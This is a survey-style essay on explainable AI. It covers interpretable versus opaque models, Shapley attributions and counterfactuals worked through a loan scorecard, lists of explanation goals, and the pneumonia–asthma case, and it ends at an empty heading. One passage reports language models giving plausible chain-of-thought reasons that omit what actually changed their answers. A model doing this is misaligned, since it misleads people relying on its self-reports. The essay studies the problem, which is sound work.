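# The goals of explainable AI, and whether explainability slows the adoption of AI systems

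## What it means to explain an AI system, and to slow its adoption

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems produce. Early systems had less need of it. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, applied rules written by hand and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. Most AI systems today learn from data instead. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit past examples, and nobody writes a rule that a doctor or a loan applicant could read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes explainability as a barrier that came with these newer methods and that the older rule-based systems did not face.

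Explainability is how accurately and clearly someone can tell a given audience why an AI system produced an output. People disagree about how much explainability is possible and what its drawbacks are. A common criticism is that it slows the adoption of useful AI, but this combines two different claims. A hypothetical loan decision will help define the terms first.

### Interpretable models and opaque models

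Suppose a lender scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 650 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 40 × (missed payments − 1) − (debt as a percentage of income − 30)

The lender takes off 30 more points if the applicant has two or more missed payments and debt above 40%. An applicant with an income of 35,000, three missed payments and debt at 45% loses 10 points on income, 80 on missed payments, 15 on debt and 30 on the combination. She ends at 515, below the pass mark of 600, so the lender turns her down.

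The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the strictest version of this property simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Simulatability depends on a model's size as much as its type. A rule list with thousands of entries fails the test, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) could be more transparent than such a list. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, so a model that passes the test needs no separate explanation.

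An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible reasons: the function is too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model addresses only secrecy. If a lender hid its scorecard, the scorecard would be a black box to loan applicants but not to the lender's staff, and publishing it would let applicants follow it too. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a large neural network would leave it about as opaque as before.

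For an opaque model, people usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the fact. This account may be wrong, a problem the scorecard does not have. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output its faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes this as matching the causal factors behind the output. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could track the scores quite well and still be unfaithful to the calculation behind them.

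Researchers and standards bodies use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues collected definitions from the technical literature in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022) and found that some researchers equate the two terms, while more separate them, though not in the same way. Rudin keeps "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and complains that "explanation" has come to mean a second model that imitates the first. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model, and explainability covers the active steps that clarify how it works. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, the US standards institute NIST says that explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, and what the output means to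 the user. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge the inconsistency. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" as the umbrella term and defines it relative to a given human audience. The inconsistency makes survey answers hard to interpret, because a manager who reports that the firm uses "explainable AI" may mean a scorecard or a neural network accompanied by an explanatory chart.

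### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit or blame for an output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case and takes the shares from the simple model. Other methods use the Shapley value from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Each employee's fair pay is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues.

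With a model, the features play the part of employees and the output plays the part of profit. A feature cannot simply stay at home, however, because the formula needs some number for it. One solution, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, is to pick a comparison case and give every absent feature its value from there. Write v(S) for the score when the features in the set S take the applicant's values and the others take the baseline's. The Shapley value of feature i is then

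φᵢ = the average, over all orderings of the features, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S holds the features that come before i in the ordering.

The baseline here is an applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and debt at 30%, who scores 650. The refused applicant scores 135 points lower. One can change the three features from the baseline's values to the refused applicant's one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and record how the score changes at each step.

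| Order of switching | Income | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, missed payments, debt | −10 | −80 | −45 |
| income, debt, missed payments | −10 | −110 | −15 |
| missed payments, income, debt | −10 | −80 | −45 |
| missed payments, debt, income | −10 | −80 | −45 |
| debt, income, missed payments | −10 | −110 | −15 |
| debt, missed payments, income | −10 | −110 | −15 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−10** | **−95** | **−30** |

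The three values add up to −135, the whole gap. Only the 30-point joint penalty moves between columns. It applies once both of its conditions are met, so it is counted under whichever of missed payments and debt comes later in the ordering. Each comes later in three of the six orderings, so each is assigned 15 points of the penalty on average. Missed payments therefore account for 80 points of their own plus 15, and debt for 15 of its own plus 15. The equal split comes from averaging over the orderings, since the lender's formula doesn't assign the penalty to either factor.

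Lundberg and Lee built the best-known version of the method, SHAP, which averages over a population instead of using one baseline case. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties, including that the shares sum to the model's output and that a feature's share does not fall when the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much as before. The shares are unique only once someone has decided what an absent feature means, and that choice changes the answer. With a baseline income of 30,000, the same applicant's income would add 10 points instead of subtracting 10. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical tools estimate them.

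A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. In the invented case, the applicant would have passed with a score of 625 if she had missed one payment instead of three, because she would have recovered the 80 points and avoided the joint penalty. An income of 77,500 would also have been enough, bringing her score to exactly 600. Changing her debt alone would not have been enough, since she would have scored 590 even with no debt.

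Wachter and colleagues would ideally give the smallest change that alters the result, but they acknowledge that it may not be the most useful one, because some facts about a person are hard to change. This applicant cannot undo her missed payments. A counterfactual describes facts outside the model, and the lender can supply it without disclosing its formula. It also gives different information from an attribution. Debt has a share of −30 in the table, but lowering her debt to the baseline's 30% would gain the applicant 45 points, because it would remove the whole joint penalty. She would still fail, with a score of 560.

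Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. If the lender gave the application to such a model, the text might focus on the missed payments and read much like a loan officer's memo, but it wouldn't establish whether the missed payments had affected the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how these models reason, describes experiments in which models changed their answers when only the order of the multiple-choice options changed, and gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the reordering.

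Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step in a model's reasoning matters. They stopped small language models at each step of a mathematics solution and had them finish from there 50 times. They defined a step's importance as the change it made to the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model remarked at two separate steps that there might be a mistake. The first remark did not change the chance, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models that tried to identify the important steps by reading the text did better than a crude baseline, but fell well short of the best performance the measurements allowed. A person who can read every line of a chain of thought may still not know which lines mattered.

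Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internals. A language model turns input words into output words by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out what these represent and how one leads to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim as finding the algorithm that the model implements, whereas older methods looked for inputs or components that correlate with its behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers manipulate the internals directly to establish causal claims. If the lender replaced its scorecard with a neural network, researchers might look for a component that becomes active only when missed payments and debt are both high, switch it off, and see whether the score rises by about 30.

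The results of such work are hard for outsiders to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that training scores the text by how well the original activations can be reconstructed from it, and that a good score does not make the text an explanation. The objection seems fair, though limited. Readable text about a model's internals needs to be checked for faithfulness, just as a chain of thought does.

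### Two claims about adoption

"Explainability slows adoption" can mean that the demand for explanations keeps systems out of use. A regulator or a cautious customer asks for reasons, the best-performing system cannot supply them, and the organisation does not use it. The phrase can also mean nearly the reverse, that a lack of explanations holds systems back and better explanations would bring them into use sooner. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have the second meaning in mind when they list explainability among the main barriers to the practical use of AI. Wachter and colleagues lean the same way, since they expect explanations to build the trust that public acceptance requires. But they also list problems that a demand for explanation can cause an organisation: the technical difficulty of meeting it, the exposure of trade secrets, risks to other people's privacy, and applicants who learn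 to game the system.

Both claims can fit the same event. Suppose the lender has a neural network that predicts defaults better than its scorecard, but is under a duty to explain, meaning a legal or supervisory rule that it give reasons for automated or AI-assisted decisions. The notices that US lenders must send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when they refuse credit are an example. The lender's lawyers doubt that the network's reasons would satisfy the rule, so they block the launch. Either repealing the rule or producing a faithful explanation would have allowed the launch. To tell the claims apart, we have to ask whether each change would work without the other. Repeal would achieve little if the lender's own risk officers would refuse an unexplained model anyway, and a clearer chart on the screen wouldn't help much if the rule requires something that no current method can deliver.

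Much of the evidence also concerns reliance, whereas the dispute is about adoption. Adoption is an organisation's decision to put a system into use, and how widely it then uses it. Reliance is how far a person follows a system's advice, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system its doctors ignore has adoption with little reliance. ISO/IEC addresses reliance when it suggests that explainability can help users decide how much to rely on a system. NIST addresses adoption when it advises that a decision to deploy should rest on a system's trustworthiness, risks, costs and benefits in context. An experiment in which explanations lead people to accept more advice is direct evidence about reliance but only indirect evidence about adoption. The increase may also be undesirable if some of the extra advice was wrong.

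Slowing adoption can also mean several things. An organisation that faces a demand for explanation may launch the system later but unchanged, redesign it, for instance by choosing a simpler model from the start, or abandon the project. Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The demand for interpretability shaped the product, but lenders still got a scoring system. This counts as lost adoption if adoption means the use of opaque models, but not if it means the use of automated scoring systems. Whether a delay or an abandonment does harm also depends on how well the system would have worked, which an organisation that never launched it may be unable to know.

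## The goals that explanations are meant to serve

Whether an explanation is worth waiting for depends on what someone wants to use it for. A refused loan applicant may want to know how to qualify next time. A loan officer may want to know whether to override the applicant's score, and a regulator may want to investigate a suspicion that the lender treats women worse than men. A single chart of feature attributions, which show how much each input contributed to the score, is unlikely to meet all three needs. Researchers have listed the goals of explanations many times, first for rule-based systems and shopping recommendations, later for models that learn from data, and most recently for language models.

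### Advice to customers

Buchanan and Shortliffe, who worked on MYCIN, named debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as goals for explanations in rule-based systems. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace later lists of goals to theirs. Acceptance, which is close to adoption, has therefore been a goal of explanation from early on.

The best-known early list of goals is for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims, which Tintarev (2023) presented again in a lecture years later. To apply them to the loan example, suppose the lender's website recommends one of its loans to each visitor and adds a sentence saying why.

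Transparency means that the sentence explains how the site chose the loan. Scrutability means that the visitor can correct the site, say about her income, and that her correction changes the recommendation. Trust, on this list, means that she becomes more confident in the site. Effectiveness means that the explanation helps her make a good decision, and persuasiveness that it gets her to take the loan, which is mainly what the lender wants. Efficiency means that she decides faster, and satisfaction that she finds the site easier or more pleasant to use.

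An explanation can achieve one of these aims and miss another. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that "It is a funny comedy" may be effective in helping someone choose a film, but it is not transparent if the system picked the film because people with similar tastes had liked it.

Effectiveness and persuasiveness are easier to confuse, because a visitor may accept a recommendation whether the explanation helped her decide well or only persuaded her. A study that counted only accepted recommendations would generally record both cases as successes. Tintarev and Masthoff separate the two with a measure from earlier work on book recommendations, in which the user rates an item after reading the explanation and again after trying the item. If the visitor gives the loan five out of five after reading the explanation and two after a year of repayments, the explanation persuaded her without helping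 her decide well.

### What accuracy leaves out

A refused applicant has no product to choose, so the customer's aims don't fit her case well. Lipton looked at predictive models more generally and asked why someone who already knows a model's error rate would want anything else. Lipton answered that an error rate covers only what the designers could write down as a formal objective and measure on past data. People also care about things that are hard to formalize and measure this way, and the papers Lipton reviewed gave five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

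Trust has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, the lender's risk manager can get it from a good record on past loans, and an explanation adds nothing. It may also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding is useful. In Lipton's most demanding sense, trust is a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. The lender loses little by letting the model decide if it errs mainly on applicants whom loan officers also misjudge, but has a reason to keep the officers involved if they would judge those applicants correctly. An explanation would serve this kind of trust by helping the manager find out which applicants the model misjudges.

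Some people want an explanation to identify causes, so that they know what to change to get a different outcome. Suppose the lender based its scorecard on past records, in which heavily indebted borrowers defaulted more often. A manager might propose refinancing their debts to reduce defaults. But if illness had caused both the debts and the defaults, refinancing might prevent few defaults. The manager can draw a hypothesis from the explanation, but only a proper test, such as offering refinancing to randomly chosen borrowers, could show whether it is right.

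Transferability is about whether a model will keep working in conditions unlike those it learned from. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. According to the textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, the researchers noticed the problem only because their model was interpretable. A lender's model could similarly rate heavily indebted borrowers as low risk if staff had always phoned them before each payment was due. The lender's data scientist would need an explanation that exposed this pattern before the lender stopped the calls.

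The goal of informativeness is to help the person who makes the final decision. Lipton compares a model that gives only its output to an adviser who names a conference for a student's paper without giving a reason. The student cannot combine that answer with what she already knows. A loan officer who sees only "refuse" has the same problem. Showing the officer reasons or a few similar past cases would achieve this goal if it led to better decisions than the recommendation alone.

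Fairness is a goal for applicants and regulators, since a model can predict accurately and still discriminate. Lipton connects fairness with contestability, which was then part of proposed European rules. An explanation is contestable only if it contains claims that someone could prove false and the organisation changes the decision when they are. The applicant could dispute "You missed three payments", for example, but "Your profile did not meet our criteria" contains nothing specific to dispute. If two of the missed payments belonged to another person with the same name, her correct score would be 625 and the lender ought to reverse its refusal.

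In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that part of the problem has been left out. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. A lender with records of only 200 borrowers will make uncertain predictions, but a statistician can estimate how uncertain they are. If the lender never considered that its model might penalise people for living near a closed factory, that estimate will not reveal the omission.

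They describe five situations of this kind:

- **Scientific understanding:** an economist wants to learn why people default but cannot state in advance what would count as knowledge.
- **Safety:** the lender cannot list every combination of circumstances in which its system might fail.
- **Ethics:** the lender can bar the use of sex and race and still miss a bias that nobody thought of.
- **Mismatched objectives:** the model predicts default, while the lender also cares about profit or about keeping customers.
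- **Competing objectives:** more personal data would improve the predictions at a cost to privacy, and nobody has settled how much accuracy a given loss of privacy is worth.

In each situation, an explanation succeeds if it shows the effect of the gap to someone who can act on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanation as only one way to do this. Some kinds of fairness and privacy have formal definitions, so researchers can test a model against them without understanding how the model works. The lender, for example, could compare refusal rates for men and women with similar repayment histories.

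They also say that nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied and tested a system so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include advertising software and aircraft collision avoidance. Lives depend on collision avoidance, so on this account high stakes alone do not create the need for explanation. People could still disagree about whether a system has been tested thoroughly enough, as a lender and its regulator easily could.

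### Justifying, controlling, improving and discovering

A year later, in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) drew on 381 papers to reduce the reasons for wanting explanations to four. They named each reason with a verb that describes what a person does with an explanation.

Justification means giving reasons for a particular outcome, especially an unexpected one. An applicant with a high income who was refused a loan would want to know why, and an auditor would want a record that could be used to defend the refusal as fair and lawful. Control means finding flaws and preventing them from causing harm. For example, an explanation might show an engineer that the system was reading blank income fields as zero. Improvement requires a measurable gain, such as fewer wrong refusals after the engineer acts on an explanation. Discovery means learning something new from the model.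 Adadi and Berrada give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than people do and whose strategies people would like to learn. A lender would make a discovery if its model revealed an unknown warning sign of default and later data confirmed it.

*Goals of Interpretability* treats control as part of improvement, on the view that debugging a model is a way of improving it. Its author entered a competition to forecast water supply and found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the model's most important input. Looking for better snow data then helped improve the forecasts. The competition also required reports for the officials who allocate water, who might question an unusually low forecast if the reasons for it conflicted with what they knew. The same attribution could therefore help the modeller improve the forecasts and justify them to the officials.

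*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes three reasons for wanting explanations from medical AI: to check properties such as fairness and legality, to manage social interaction, and to discover new insights. Managing social interaction includes justifying a decision to colleagues and patients. A loan officer who has to tell a customer why the bank refused her may want an explanation for much the same reason.

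Adadi and Berrada report an objection from Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, who noted that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions and thought that one could judge an AI system's credibility by watching its outputs over time. The objection is strong when the goal is control, because a record of outputs can show whether the lender's model predicts defaults well and whether it refuses one group more often. Such a record helps much less with justification, because the applicant with two wrongly recorded payments cannot learn from it what to dispute. Adadi and Berrada grant that explanation is expensive and not always necessary. They think the need for it depends on how opaque the system is and how serious its errors are, so targeted advertising needs little explanation and medical diagnosis needs a good deal.

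### Who is asking

Explanations can serve different goals for different people. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), system builders want to know whether a system works as intended and complies with equality law, while the people it judges want to know whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides stakeholders into four communities and finds that developers mainly want explanations for quality assurance: testing, debugging and making applications more robust. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) call the answers to experts' questions "inside" explanations and the answers society needs "outside" explanations. They think existing methods serve experts better, since these methods often fail to give reasons for a system's decision that are both true to the model and understandable.

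Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand to a given audience. By this definition, it makes little sense to call a model explainable without saying to whom. The lender's formula explains the score to an analyst, but not to an applicant who cannot follow it.

They also compiled nine goals from the literature and assigned audiences to each. The table shows these, along with the number of references they list for each goal and an example of what would meet that goal at the lender.

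| Goal | Main audiences | References | What would meet it at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Everyone | 111 | The loan officer decides better with the explanation than with the score alone |
| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 | The data scientist can foresee where the model will fail with a new group of borrowers |
| Accessibility | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 | A branch manager without technical training can help to correct the model |
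| Confidence | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 | The risk manager learns how stable the score is under small changes in the data |
| Fairness | People affected, regulators | 14 | A regulator can see whether sex or race influences the score, directly or through other inputs |
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts, people affected | 9 | The loan officer can judge whether the model will act as intended on the next case |
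| Interactivity | Domain experts, people affected | 8 | The applicant can change an input and see what happens to the score |
| Causality | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 | A manager gets an idea about the causes of default that a later study confirms |
| Privacy awareness | People affected, regulators | 1 | A regulator can find out whether the model has stored details of individual borrowers |

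Several of these goals are not among Lipton's five. Accessibility and interactivity let people outside the technical team help shape the system. Confidence refers to a model's stability, as distinct from the trust people place in it. Privacy awareness was nearly absent from the literature.

Some researchers call trust the primary aim of explainable AI, yet only nine references appear under trustworthiness, compared with 111 under informativeness. A reference can appear under several goals. The gap is partly due to how broad informativeness is. Almost any method that extracts simple rules from a complicated model provides information about that model, so its inventors can claim this goal without studying users. The counts also reflect what researchers write in their papers, which may differ from what applicants or regulators want.

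Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, instead describes most research as aiming to let people assess whether a decision is justified, with control and improvement as secondary goals. Some of the disagreement is probably about labels. A researcher whose chart shows that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 95 points can say that the chart informs the reader or that it justifies the refusal.

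Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that almost none of the papers they reviewed fully agreed on which goals an explainable model should meet. Their own list of nine goals shows how hard it is to settle on a list, because it omits compliance with regulation, which they name alongside understanding the model as a goal that all audiences share. *Artificial intelligence explainability* puts both near the top of its list of purposes, with clarity as a precondition for everything else, followed by compliance with law, regulation or best practice.

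The audience also affects how much of the model an explanation has to cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone looking for bias may need the general patterns in a model (global interpretability), while someone who needs a justification wants the reasons for one decision (local interpretability). The attribution table for the refused applicant is local, so she can learn a good deal from it about her own score, but a regulator can learn very little about how the lender treats women.

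### From understanding to getting what one wanted

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from the people involved rather than the methods. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who decide to put a system into use. From more than 100 publications, they collected 29 things these groups want, which the paper calls desiderata.

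Many of these goals match ones already described, but some are new. A regulator wants accountability, which means being able to tell whether the credit bureau, the developer or the loan officer made the mistake after a wrongful refusal. The loan officer wants autonomy, which means she can still reach her own judgement after seeing the system's advice. Informed consent requires that the applicant know enough about automated scoring to agree to it. Education means that a new officer learns the system's peculiarities, and verification means that a developer can check whether the system does what it should.

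What deployers want bears most directly on adoption. Langer and colleagues say deployers mainly want legal compliance and acceptance. The worst case for a deployer is a system that works properly but goes unused because users reject it. They found little evidence on acceptance. Of the 29 publications they list as saying that explainability research can improve it, 27 offered no empirical test.

Their main contribution is to set out the steps between a method and a satisfied person. A method provides information, the information changes what someone understands, and that understanding affects whether she gets what she wanted. Context influences the later steps. A loan officer with two minutes per case may understand less from a long report than from a short one, and an applicant who understands why she was refused gains little if the lender hears no appeals.

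Researchers can test understanding separately, for instance by asking people to predict what a model will do. Suppose a loan officer has to predict the result for an applicant with an income of 45,000, two missed payments and debt at 42%. If she overlooks the joint penalty, she will expect a score of 608 and a pass, but the true score is 578. If explanations didn't improve her decisions, this test could show whether she misunderstood the model or understood it and still decided badly.

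Langer and colleagues also divide the satisfaction of each desideratum into an epistemic part, being able to tell whether the system has the desired property, and a substantial part, the system actually having it. An explanation might show a regulator that the lender's system penalises women, but the system remains unfair until the lender changes it. The two parts are harder to separate for autonomy, because understanding the system's advice itself makes an officer freer to depart from it. This may be the most useful distinction in the literature on goals, because explanations are often advocated as a way to make systems fair or safe, but an explanation by itself can only provide knowledge about whether they are.

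A goal must be defined precisely before anyone can judge whether a method meets it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that researchers should translate each informal need into a formal requirement, and predicts that this will produce several different notions of a correct explanation. Its example is recourse, the goal of the applicant who asks what she could do to pass. Karimi and colleagues define it as the smallest set of actions that would produce the desired output, given a causal model of how the inputs affect one another.

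The difference from a plain counterfactual can be large. If her debt ratio stayed at 45%, the refused applicant would need an income of 77,500 to pass. But the ratio is debt divided by income, so it falls as her income rises. If she still owed 15,750 and earned about 54,500, her ratio would drop to about 29%, she would avoid the joint penalty, and her score would reach 600. Both figures describe the scorecard correctly, but only the lower one is what she would need to earn, because it accounts for the fall in her ratio.

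### Language models

Recent lists of goals for explaining language models include most of the older goals. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) names scientific discovery, debugging, reliability and trust. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) sorts goals by audience, much as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did, and lists debugging and performance as goals for developers. It adds that an explanation's timing and format, as well as its content, should suit the audience.

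*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) covers explanations that a language model writes in response to a prompt. The taxonomy groups goals and audience with task and data under context, and treats the production of the explanation and its evaluation as separate dimensions. If the lender used a language model to write refusal letters, an auditor following this taxonomy would record who reads the letters and why before judging their quality.

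*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) holds that explanations should serve political goals, namely contestability, fairness and democratic accountability, as well as understanding. It also distinguishes faithfulness from truthfulness, which matters more once a model writes its own explanations. A letter that attributes a loan refusal to three missed payments is truthful if the applicant did miss them, but faithful only if they influenced the decision.

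*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) ties users' trust to calibration, meaning whether a model can reliably indicate the limits of its knowledge. Given the doubts about faithfulness, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) proposes judging models' explanations of themselves by whether they help people make informed decisions and take concrete actions. This standard has some appeal for a loan officer, who can check an explanation's claims against the applicant's file and use the true ones regardless of how the model reached its output. It works less well for the applicant. If her rejection letter cites missed payments but the model's decision was based on her postcode, she may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. An explanation seems to need a good deal of faithfulness to be actionable whenever the action is meant to change the model's output.

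### Where the goals conflict

Trust is the clearest case of one word being used for opposed goals. Tintarev and Masthoff define it as greater confidence in the system, while Langer and colleagues define it as confidence that matches what the system deserves. Under both definitions, an explanation should raise confidence when users are sceptical of a good system. When the system is poor, raising confidence serves the first goal but works against the second. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes from earlier research that explanations can make people surer of an AI system's outputs without making their judgements more accurate. An explanation that calibrated trust properly would sometimes reduce the use of a system, which would be the right outcome if the system were bad.

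Lipton warns that a designer who tunes explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as leadership, which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A lender could do this unintentionally by testing several styles of refusal letter and keeping the one that drew the fewest complaints. In studies with films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff found that even well-meant tailoring of explanations to each user's interests made decisions worse, although users may have liked the explanations better.

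Openness can conflict with privacy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that an explanation may reveal that a model has stored private information, and that outsiders who can explain the model's internal relationships may also extract it. If the lender justified a refusal by showing the applicant three similar borrowers who had defaulted, she might recognise one of them.

Openness can also help people game the system. US credit scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use, and Lipton observes that someone can improve this ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without making them any more able to repay. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks why she scored badly on a selection test, when the answer might let later applicants beat the test. They conclude that some of the things people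 want from a system are not justified, or not in every context. Disclosure is riskiest for a lender when an input is easy to change and only loosely connected with repayment. By contrast, an applicant who learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time has done what the lender hoped for.

Making an explanation simpler can make it less complete. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, say that an explanation should be understandable to its intended reader and correctly reflect how the system works. They recognise that these requirements can conflict, because a detailed account may be accurate but hard to understand. In their example, a professor of neuroscience describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. "You missed three payments" is clear to the refused applicant,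 but it leaves out the joint penalty. The right amount of detail also depends on how much time the reader has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a hospital bedside with investigations of discrimination, where a reader may be willing to spend hours on an explanation.

The table below groups the goals by what a person does with the explanation. The grouping is approximate, and some goals belong in two rows.

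| Use of the explanation | Tintarev and Masthoff | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Adadi and Berrada | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Language-model papers, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the system works | Transparency | | | | Informativeness | Transparency, education | |
| Finding and fixing faults | Scrutability | Transferability | Safety, mismatched objectives | Control, improve | Transferability, confidence, accessibility, interactivity | Verification, debugging, robustness, performance | Debugging, reliability |
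| Making a good decision | Effectiveness, efficiency | Informativeness | | | Informativeness | Effectiveness, efficiency, usefulness | Actionability |
| Knowing when to rely on the system | | Trust, as readiness to hand over control | | | Trustworthiness | Trust, trustworthiness | Calibration |
| Winning people over | Trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction | Trust, as a feeling of ease | | | | Acceptance, satisfaction | User trust |
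| Judging or contesting a decision | Scrutability | Fair and ethical decisions | Ethics | Justify | Fairness | Fairness, ethics, accountability, legal compliance | Contestability, fairness, democratic accountability |
| Learning about the world | | Causality | Scientific understanding | Discover | Causality | Science | Discovery |
| Protecting privacy, or weighing it against other aims | | | Competing objectives | | Privacy awareness | Privacy | |

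## Whether explanations achieve those goals

### Causality

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death came from a mid-1990s research project. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

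The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. A less accurate but readable rule-based system had learned from the project's data that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, such as by retraining them without that input. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) says the team worried more about patterns that nobody had found yet. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned to rate them low-risk would have recommended sending them home.

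In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can read each score off a graph. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

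The graphs helped the researchers ask good questions about causes, but the researchers needed other knowledge to answer them. They understood the asthma pattern because they knew that hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. They had no such knowledge about a small jump in risk at age 67, which might have come from retirement, a change of health insurance, some unmeasured factor or chance. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs reflect correlations, and that some would change if they added or removed other features and retrained the model.

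Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that most later accounts of the case have misdiagnosed the problem. The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the hospitals needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, which was not true of patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues agree that the case shows the value of interpretable models, but they object to fixing the model by changing the asthma score by hand. Their objection is strong, because editing one score protects only the patients whose problem someone has noticed, and the model still predicts survival with hospital care rather than survival at home.

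### Transferability

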